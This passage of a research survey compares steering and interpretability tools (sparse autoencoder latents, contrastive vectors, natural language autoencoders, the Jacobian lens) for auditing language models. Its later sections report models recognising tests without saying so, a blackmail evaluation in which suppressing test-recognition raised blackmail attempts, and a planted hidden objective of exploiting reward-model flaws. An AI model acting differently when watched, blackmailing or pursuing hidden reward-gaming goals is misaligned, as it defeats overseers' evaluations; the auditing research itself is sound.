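| The same, with similar latents added | 69 / 63 / 85 | 60 / 47 / 74 |
| Latents most informative about the behaviour | 70 / 66 / 77 | 60 / 44 / 71 |

The combined methods did clearly better on Llama, but only slightly better on Gemma and no better on knowledge conflicts. Some of the gain on Llama also came with a loss of fluency. For sentiment, the fluency score was 4.37 with the contrastive vector, 3.98 with the latents that differed most in strength, and 4.26 with the most informative latents. A higher success rate at one setting might be due as much to a stronger push as to a better direction.

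Liu and colleagues also found that replacing half of the top 100 latents with random ones from slightly further down the ranking sometimes improved steering, so the highest-ranked latents are not the best set. They attribute this to splitting, which can leave one part of a concept near the top of the ranking and another far below it. Their method therefore adds latents whose directions are similar to those of the top ones.

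A vector built from a hundred latents loses some of a dictionary's appeal, since few people will check a hundred labels. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a single latent instead, because many of the top-ranked latents responded to things like punctuation. Steering with one latent for reasoning beat steering with the difference in average activations on mathematics and matched it on a test of following instructions. At a constant strength, though, latent steering often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie reduced the strength with each token.

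Small edits to latents can also have no effect if a TopK rule is applied afterwards. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, steered a music-generating model by changing its latents and then applying the TopK rule again. If the rule keeps two latents and the strongest are at 5 and 4, raising a third from 0 to 3 does nothing, while raising it to 4.5 displaces the one at 4. The researchers wanted to raise the pitch gradually, but small changes were lost, so they used a controller that increases the strength until the target latents become active. Adding the decoder column directly to the activation would avoid this threshold.

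### Damage to fluency and ability

Strong steering can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) links this drift to repetitive and less fluent text, and reduces the drift by rescaling each edited activation to its original length. In AxBench, increasing steering strength lowered the instruction score for every method.

Steering with latents can severely reduce a model's accuracy even when it changes the behaviour as intended. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), it reduced accuracy from 87 to 73 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66 to 46 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Simple prompting changed the behaviour modestly and left accuracy about the same. These results cover one steering method and one benchmark.

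Steering a model towards one behaviour can change others, and these side effects are hard to predict from the directions of the steering vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, even when steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23 percent of the side effects, so checking that they are nearly at right angles does not rule out side effects.

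Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, testing 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Besides fluency and relevance, they tested knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and responses to harmful requests. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more side effects. Methods that trained their vectors generally balanced concept strength against side effects better than those that only averaged activations. When the user wrote in another language, steering often still worked, but replies became less fluent and less relevant.

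Prompting may do less damage because it acts selectively. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, subtracted a model's activations without a steering prompt from its activations with one, for the same reply. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained edits of the form

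$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,v$$

where *w* and *b* determine how strongly to steer at each token. They trained some versions to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations and others to make the prompted replies more likely. The best versions compared well with prompting on AxBench. When Yang and colleagues tested a version that edits every layer of the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. The two results are compatible, because AxBench's only measures of side effects are fluency and relevance to the instruction.

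### When activation edits are worth using

For a developer who wants a chatbot to mention a topic or adopt a tone, prompting is the sensible default. It scores higher, takes almost no effort to try and usually does less harm.

Some behaviours are hard to get from a prompt. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can judge an argument's logic without being swayed by whether its conclusion is believable. On English problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 69.9 when prompted to reason step by step, 98.3 with steering and 98.8 with fine-tuning. Because steering suppresses the content of the text, strong steering sharply reduced performance on factual questions, so it makes sense to apply it only to the logic problems.

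Users can also adjust the strength of an activation edit. Yang and colleagues point out that this lets users who accept the side effects make a model express a concept more strongly. An edit doesn't depend on text in the prompt, which a malicious user may be able to override.

The case for activation edits is strongest in research and auditing, where the aim is often to learn what a direction does. Jørgensen and Hansen regard latent steering as "controlled damage" that is of limited use in products but a good way to check whether a label is right. Prompting can't replace steering for that purpose. An auditor also can't easily use a prompt to stop a model from suspecting a test, because a statement that the situation is real might itself look suspicious.

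### What would settle the question

The comparison needs one set of concepts that doesn't come from any dictionary's labels. Researchers would train or select every method, including ReFT-r1, a well-tuned LoRA and the combined methods, on the same examples. They would try the same number of layer and strength settings for each. If a dictionary has no suitable latent for a concept, that should count as a failure, since a user would face the same problem. To separate the sources of Jørgensen and Hansen's gain, the experiment should also test every combination of old or new labels, random or selected latents, and fixed or individually tuned strengths.

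The results should show how much damage each method does at a given level of the behaviour, rather than one score at the best strength. The test should cover removing concepts as well as adding them, and its comparison of partial suppression and zeroing should include contrastive directions.

People should also check a sample of the judge's scores. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a case in which a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge scored the output zero for the concept. Their trial with students found no clear bias towards any method, but it was too small to rule out bias.

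## Whether a contrastive direction captures the intended behaviour

Researchers who use contrastive methods choose which behaviour to target, but the direction they get may not capture it. The direction may instead encode a property that accompanied the behaviour in the examples, such as reply length. It may also strengthen the behaviour on some inputs and weaken it on others, or work only in the setting the examples came from.

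### Steerability and inputs that move the wrong way

Early steering experiments mostly reported averages over many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a test for individual inputs. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured how much the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, to the one that doesn't, $y^-$:

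$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

They measured this preference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give preferences of −1, 1 and 3, the steerability is 2. A slope of zero means steering has no effect, and a negative slope means adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

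The average slope can be positive even when some slopes are negative. If the slope is 2 on seven questions and −1 on three others, the average is (14 − 3)/10 = 1.1, so the vector appears to work even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on three of the ten questions. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the vector had the opposite effect on almost half of the inputs. Some datasets had two separate clusters of slopes, perhaps because what people regard as one behaviour is several behaviours in the model.

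Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from prompts written in seven ways. All seven strengthened the behaviour on average across 36 datasets, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the dataset. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but steered about equally well, so it is hard to argue that each had recovered the model's one direction for that behaviour.

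For an auditor, a small average effect is ambiguous. The vector may do nothing, or it may push different inputs in opposite directions.

### Answer letters as a confound

The question format explains some of the variation between inputs. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters so that they would cancel out of the vector. Even so, some vectors worked better when (A) marked the behaviour and others when (B) did, and there were similar differences between "Yes" and "No". In some datasets, these differences accounted for much of the variation. The model may be easier to push towards one letter than the other, even if the vector doesn't encode the letter.

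If answer letters aren't balanced across behaviours, a vector may encode the letter instead of the behaviour. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from descriptions of social situations in which A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters on new questions. When A stands for "expected", the "expected" vector should favour A if it encodes the meaning and C if it encodes the letter.

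The vectors mostly followed the answer letters. With the original letter assignment, steering moved the model's preference by 4.63 on a scale of log probabilities. After reassignment, the shift was between 3.00 and 4.13 towards the old letter and between −0.97 and 2.18 towards the intended meaning. A component with 15 percent of the vectors' squared length produced 96 percent of the letter effect, but removing it did not make the vectors follow the meaning better. When the researchers read the activations before the answer options appeared, the letter effect almost disappeared.

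This is a harsher case than ordinary contrastive activation addition because the researchers deliberately kept the letters fixed while building the vectors. The result also depends on the data, since the vectors followed the meaning on a set of moral judgments about actions.

Another confound can arise when researchers contrast a model's correct answers with its mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If nearly all the mistakes are on one kind of sentence pair, the difference in means will capture a preference for one label, and steering may raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

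### New prompts and open-ended replies

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and checked whether the original vectors still worked. Datasets that were highly steerable before the change usually stayed that way, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steerability was lower on average, and vectors tended to transfer worse when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

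In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Moderate steering worked on new questions from the same source, but it made no clear difference on 540 questions written to resemble real requests.

More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, since returns diminished at around 80. Even low-strength steering also increased the smaller model's perplexity on its own normal replies for almost every topic tested.

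Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist this damage better, and the 70-billion-parameter model's text did stay coherent at greater strengths. But their MMLU results don't fit this conclusion. With vectors built from 89 examples and applied at the same nominal strength, the smaller model's score rose by 3.7 percent while the larger model's fell by 8.4 percent.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate or understate a vector's effect on open-ended replies. Gao, Peng and colleagues applied Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors to two Llama 2 models. The vector for making up facts worked in both multiple-choice and open-ended replies. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusal in open-ended replies. The flattery vector increased flattery only in open-ended replies.

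Vectors built from full replies do much better on open-ended questions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had three models write replies under opposing instructions and averaged the activations over each reply. At the best layer of Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the score for making up facts from 0.28 to 1.00, the maximum. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the score for wanting to survive rose only from 0.39 to 0.45. Much of the problem therefore comes from moving from one format to another, although some behaviours are hard to steer even when the format stays the same.

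Persona vectors also come from full replies, but they may not transfer to every task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports uneven transfer between tasks and warns that vectors may be unreliable for detecting traits in training data that differs from the examples used to build the vectors. For example, a persona vector that finds sycophantic replies in ordinary chats might miss them in code reviews.

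However, failure in one setting doesn't prove that a vector is useless. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model acknowledge the cues in its prompt that influenced its answers. Some vectors had no effect on the dataset they were built from but worked on another. The effect depended more on which dataset the researchers applied a vector to than on which one they built it from.

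### Differences between types of behaviour

Some traits, such as "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, never yield a usable contrast. Among those that do, success varies with the type of behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with telling the model which persona to adopt. The table gives average scores out of 100 for showing the behaviour.

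| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Their steered replies scored high for personality traits, but a reply can be very extraverted without answering the question. Across all behaviours, steered replies averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with around 80 and 88 for prompted ones.

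They also found that as they increased the steering strength, the behaviour usually became stronger at first, then weaker as the text became incoherent. A straight line can't describe this curve, so steerability is meaningful only over a range of moderate strengths.

### Stated reasons and actual choices in games

Even in open-ended replies, a vector may change how a model talks about a behaviour without changing its decisions to match. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this with economic games, which require a choice as well as an explanation. They built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B.

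Steering with the altruism vector affected the model's decisions. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and chooses how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when the vector was added. Subtracting the vector had a weaker effect, and strong subtraction increased the gift again, so the opposite of this direction isn't simply selfishness. In another game, the model decides how much to pay someone who lost $100 because of it. At the highest steering strength, a judge's ratings of the model's altruism tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

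In one game, the model decides how much money to entrust to a partner who has previously betrayed it. When the model was steered with the forgiveness vector, the judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but it entrusted less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously and sent small sums, around $30. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the partner and considered what it might gain by investing. Sun and Zhang found the same divergence between words and choices in games about punishing others and choosing partners.

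The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had also selected the examples used to build the vectors, so the forgiveness vector may partly capture language that this judge rates as forgiving. Most tests of persona vectors rely on similar judges. All the results come from one small model, but they are a good reason to measure decisions whenever the behaviour of interest is a decision.

### Predicting steerability from separation

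If researchers could tell from the training examples whether a vector will work, they could avoid much of this testing. One measure is the discriminability index, *d′*, which Braun and colleagues applied to steering. Take the dot product of each example's activation with the vector. Let $\bar p_+$ and $\bar p_-$ be the average readings with and without the behaviour, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ the variances within the two groups. Then

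$$d' = \frac{|\bar p_+ - \bar p_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 4, *d′* is 4/2 = 2. If both variances are 1, the groups overlap less and *d′* is 4. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way when the dataset had a higher *d′*. The same was true when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

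Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups. Unlike *d′*, it counts variation in every direction, not only along the vector. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models and was 0.76 overall, so it explained about 58 percent of the variation. The correlation barely changed when they controlled for the dataset or the layer.

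One experiment tested why the ratio works, using synthetic activations with a known feature direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction. But the other features in this data were random noise that did not differ systematically between the groups. In real data, reply length or an answer letter could separate two groups just as cleanly as the intended behaviour. A high ratio therefore suggests that the direction isn't mostly noise, but not that it represents the intended behaviour.

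Separation is useful for choosing which layer to steer. Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours in three models. In multiple-choice tests, steering at the layer with the greatest separation (*d′*) achieved a median of 83 percent of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers achieved 97 percent, with 15 test runs instead of 110. Choosing layers this way also worked well for open-ended replies when they averaged activations over the whole reply, but the top layer achieved 33 percent when they used only the last token.

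Predicting whether steering will work on a single input is harder. For three behaviours with *d′* between about 5 and 10, the sign of an answer's projection onto the vector almost always matched whether the steered model had shown the behaviour. For flattery and wanting to survive, with *d′* around 2, the match was close to chance. In open-ended replies, results were inconsistent for every method of building vectors that Hundia and colleagues tried.

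Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success, with a correlation of −0.045 across their 50 behaviours. They measured only the gap between positive and negative examples, without dividing it by the variation within each group. They also scored full replies, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions. It's unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

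### Why separation doesn't establish a cause

Like a probe's accuracy, separation at one layer doesn't show that later layers use the difference.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone (2026) describes a model whose activations perfectly separate real people and things from invented ones. The direction that separates them is almost at right angles (about 83 degrees) to the one that makes the model refuse to answer. For another behaviour, whether the model outputs plain structured data or wraps it in formatting marks, a single direction worked for both detection and control. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering with directions that detect made-up facts had no corrective effect in models of several designs and sizes.

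Adding a direction can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) examined difference-in-means vectors at individual attention heads in three models. Some of these vectors detected a concept very well, but adding them consistently suppressed it. Similarly, a running air conditioner is a good sign that a room is hot, but turning it up cools the room. A head might become active when a concept is present and act to suppress it, although Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism.

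They found a way to identify inverted vectors without generating text. Adding an ordinary vector raises the concept's reading at later heads that detect it, while adding an inverted vector lowers it. Reversing the vectors they identified this way improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering isn't enough to show that the model itself uses a direction to represent a concept, and that researchers also need evidence that the effect is specific and transfers to other settings.

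### Better pairs, controls and subspaces

Defenders of contrastive methods can argue that many of these failures come from poor examples. Researchers can vary the answer letters, read activations before the options appear, or use full replies instead of multiple-choice answers. They can also discard vectors with low separation. These changes are easy to make, but they only remove confounds that researchers have thought of.

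Another reply is that controls show the vectors' effects to be specific. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours in four models, fixing the layer and strength before the final tests. The vectors clearly outperformed three kinds of control:

- random vectors of the same length
- vectors built after shuffling the labels of the examples
- vectors that disturbed the model's unrelated outputs by the same amount

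The size of each vector's effect also carried over to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But when Raj allowed scores on three ability tests to fall by no more than one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings passed the final tests of both behaviour and ability. With a three-point limit, 72.7 percent passed. Some settings that passed still damaged other abilities or transferred poorly to open-ended replies.

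One random vector isn't enough for a control, because it can shift the measure itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measure of social content in a model's stories by nearly 8 percentage points at the greatest strength, though the intended vector still raised it by 34 points relative to the random one. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left the score at about 3.2, while a vector for analogies raised it to 3.9.

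Comparisons with random vectors and with vectors made from shuffled labels can rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect, but not a confound. If the letter C always marks the behaviour in a test, a vector for C would also outperform random vectors. It would outperform the shuffled-label vectors too, because shuffling removes the confound along with the behaviour.

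Subspaces address confounds more directly. In the planted-topic test described earlier, Xenos and colleagues also tried removing the topic's direction explicitly, which requires knowing the confound. This scored 0.58, compared with 0.54 for their projection and 0.31 for the ordinary vector, so the projection did almost as well without that knowledge. In a separate comparison, 23 people rated 296 replies and ranked the steering methods in the same order as the automatic judge.

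Their method still adds a single vector. If a behaviour spans several directions, as Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal in 2025, cleaning one vector won't be enough. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* likewise concludes that vectors become unreliable when one straight direction is too simple to describe the behaviour.

### A test with frozen vectors

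Researchers could check for all of these failures by building a vector and then testing it, without further tuning, on questions where the suspected confounds are reversed. For flattery, the frank replies would be the long ones and the answer letters would be swapped. If steering still increases flattery, length and letters can't explain the effect. Researchers could also plant a hidden confound in the examples, as Xenos and colleagues did, to test whether a method can remove confounds that its user doesn't know about.

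Researchers should then test the same frozen vector on open-ended questions, unfamiliar tasks and decisions with measurable outcomes, such as the sums in Sun and Zhang's games. They should report the average effect and the share of inputs on which the vector shifts behaviour the wrong way, and compare both with the results for many random vectors. They should also remove the direction from the model's activations on inputs that naturally produce the behaviour. If the behaviour persists, the model has another way of producing it, and a monitor that measures only this direction could miss it.

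## Whether descriptions in words can replace feature dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders and contrastive methods describe activations using directions, which people then have to interpret. Two methods from 2026 produce words more directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English. The Jacobian lens uses directions, but has one for each token in the model's vocabulary, so every direction already has a name. If either method is reliable enough, auditors may not need dictionaries of latents.

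### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where one token's vector would normally go.
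2. It writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in total.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one being studied, reads this text. A final linear step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

With the original activation *h* and the estimate $\hat{h}$ both scaled to length 1, the error is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(h, \hat{h})$$

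An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.9 therefore has an error of 0.2. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first fine-tuned both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of these summaries. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning.

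Explained variance was between 0.3 and 0.4 after the summaries and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, similar to many sparse autoencoders. The two kinds of bottleneck lose different information, however. A sentence can specify that the user is a Russian speaker writing in English, while latents for "Russian", "English" and "user" don't. But a latent's strength comes from a simple formula, whereas nobody can trace a phrase in a description to a particular part of the activation.

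### Useful descriptions with false details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. Another language model that saw only the NLAs' descriptions correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense. It picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. But 76 to 93 percent of the statements in the descriptions contradicted the original text or had no support in it.

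One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave names such as Kristopher Ellis instead. Some unsupported statements may be less serious, because the test compared them only with the text before the activation, so a correct statement about what the model was planning could count as unsupported.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A wrong name in the description can still help the reconstructor if it indicates the right kind of sentence.

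The training objective can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but the average of the remaining two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. The best unit-length estimate therefore has an expected error of 2 with or without the description.

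Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy is at (0.5, 0.5), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally plausible, and the description "horizontal" makes (1, 0) more likely. In three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported statements. With the original method, unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, had found a roughly constant rate of false statements in their own NLAs.

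They recommend relying on themes more than details, and on statements that recur across neighbouring tokens, because both are more often true. But they could check this only for statements about the input text. Statements about the model's reasoning, which auditors care about most, can't be checked against the text.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the first plausible cue, the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

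They also used NLAs to look for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. Steering with a contrastive vector for being tested changed the rate in the expected direction.

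Šekrst and Geld object that the model may only represent something that differs between tests and normal use, such as an artificial style of prompt, without believing it is being tested. The method also missed cases on a blackmail test, where the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find directions by measuring what activations do to later outputs. For layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change to the activation at token *t* affects the final layer's activation at that token and every later token *t′*. They average this effect over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand texts:

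$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{final,\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector for one token. An activation's dot product with the "spider" vector estimates how strongly it inclines the model to write "spider", now or later. This estimate is an average over contexts, so if a change raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, the two effects cancel.

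The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the vectors overlap. To split up an activation, the researchers search for a sparse combination of these vectors with no negative weights. They usually allow up to 25 vectors, which is roughly the point where adding another helps no more than adding a random one. At each layer, the chosen vectors explain at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what random vectors explain.

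A sparse autoencoder with such a low score would be a failure, but this small part of the activation has large effects. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" a high score in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. If these vectors were at right angles, the swap would change an activation of (3, 1, 5), where the third coordinate stands for everything else, to (1, 3, 5). Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

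Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with contrastive vectors for unspoken steps such as "spider". To make each contrastive vector, they averaged the activations for prompts that imply the same step and subtracted the average for all steps. They split each contrastive vector into a combination of lens vectors and a remainder. The combination explained about 10 to 15 percent of the contrastive vector's variance.

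| What they swapped | New answer as expected (%) |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60 |
| Part of the contrastive vector that lens vectors explain | 61 |
| Remainder of the contrastive vector | 28 |
| Remainder, with the lens components held at their normal values | 6 |

So most of a contrastive vector's length can have little to do with its effect on this kind of reasoning.

Other computations don't depend on the lens vectors. Swapping the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one changed the model's answer about which language a passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these vectors too. When they compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder, only a small fraction of the autoencoder's latents aligned with the lens vectors. The others mostly tracked syntax and similar details, so a dictionary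 covers much that the lens leaves out.

The lens has no direction for concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the useful signal comes mainly from short-range effects and a few token positions, and proposes leaving out the rest. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses but produce many false positives.

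To audit Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues removed its directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a blackmail test. The share of replies that mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The lens therefore supports the same kind of experiment as latents and contrastive vectors, but doesn't require a dictionary or contrast pairs.

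### Words and latents on the same tasks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-objective game from the auditing section, with an AI agent as the auditor. Agents with an NLA could find the objective without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, with or without that access. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for exploiting the flaws of reward models.

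Neither tool's training texts included the invented documents that had taught the model about these flaws. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on those documents, and its descriptions sometimes named the fictional study in them. The sparse autoencoder didn't have this advantage. Auditors could use it in practice, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show that text is always the better format. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

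The result was different for behaviours that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an NLA, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

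None of the tools improved predictions about Gemma. On 1,294 predictions, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tested, and every difference was within the margin of error. The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. For only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour did the NLA's output contain an explicit claim that this part of the prompt caused it.

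This is strong evidence against relying on any of these tools to explain ordinary behaviour, especially since three of the researchers had helped to develop NLAs. The agents could only read activations, so the study didn't test clamping or other interventions. Karvonen and colleagues add that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to recognise in activations, but they still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

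They also questioned how much NLAs had contributed to the published case studies. Given only a description of Opus 4.6's language switching, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data within three attempts in all ten trials, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Both models predate the NLA results, so they couldn't have memorised the answer.

### Readable text or fixed units

Text is much easier to start with because an auditor can read a description immediately. A description may also mention something for which the dictionary has no latent. But an NLA has to generate up to 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. A trained sparse autoencoder can process far more activations,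 which makes it more suitable for monitoring.

Latents are also easier to count and compare than descriptions in words. A latent has the same direction at every token, so researchers can measure how often it is active or clamp it at a chosen value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a language model as a grader to count references to tests in NLA descriptions, and they found it hard to make the grader distinguish recognition of a test from a description of exam-like text. However, a latent's direction is fixed only within one dictionary.

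Editing with text is possible but less direct. For a poem that Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This difference is a contrastive vector built from two descriptions instead of two prompts. The steering worked about half the time.

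Descriptions can also help people interpret directions from other methods. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe differences between the activations of original and fine-tuned models. This revealed most of the secret words that researchers had trained models to conceal, but it did worse on emergent misalignment than the best existing methods for comparing models. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates descriptions of latents from their decoder directions. These combinations still use the directions and replace only their labels with text.

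### A fairer comparison

Researchers could plant a range of behaviours in several models and give the same auditor one tool at a time: an NLA, the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or contrastive vectors. The auditor should have the same amount of computing power and time with each tool. Another auditor should see only the conversations, so that the researchers can measure how much each tool adds. Some models should have nothing planted, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

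Auditors should use the tools only to propose explanations, then test those explanations by changing prompts or activations. For NLAs, researchers could also edit one statement in a description at a time and steer the model with the resulting difference. If changing a statement about the model's plans altered its behaviour as predicted, while changing an invented name had no such effect, auditors could use these edits to tell which parts of a description to trust.
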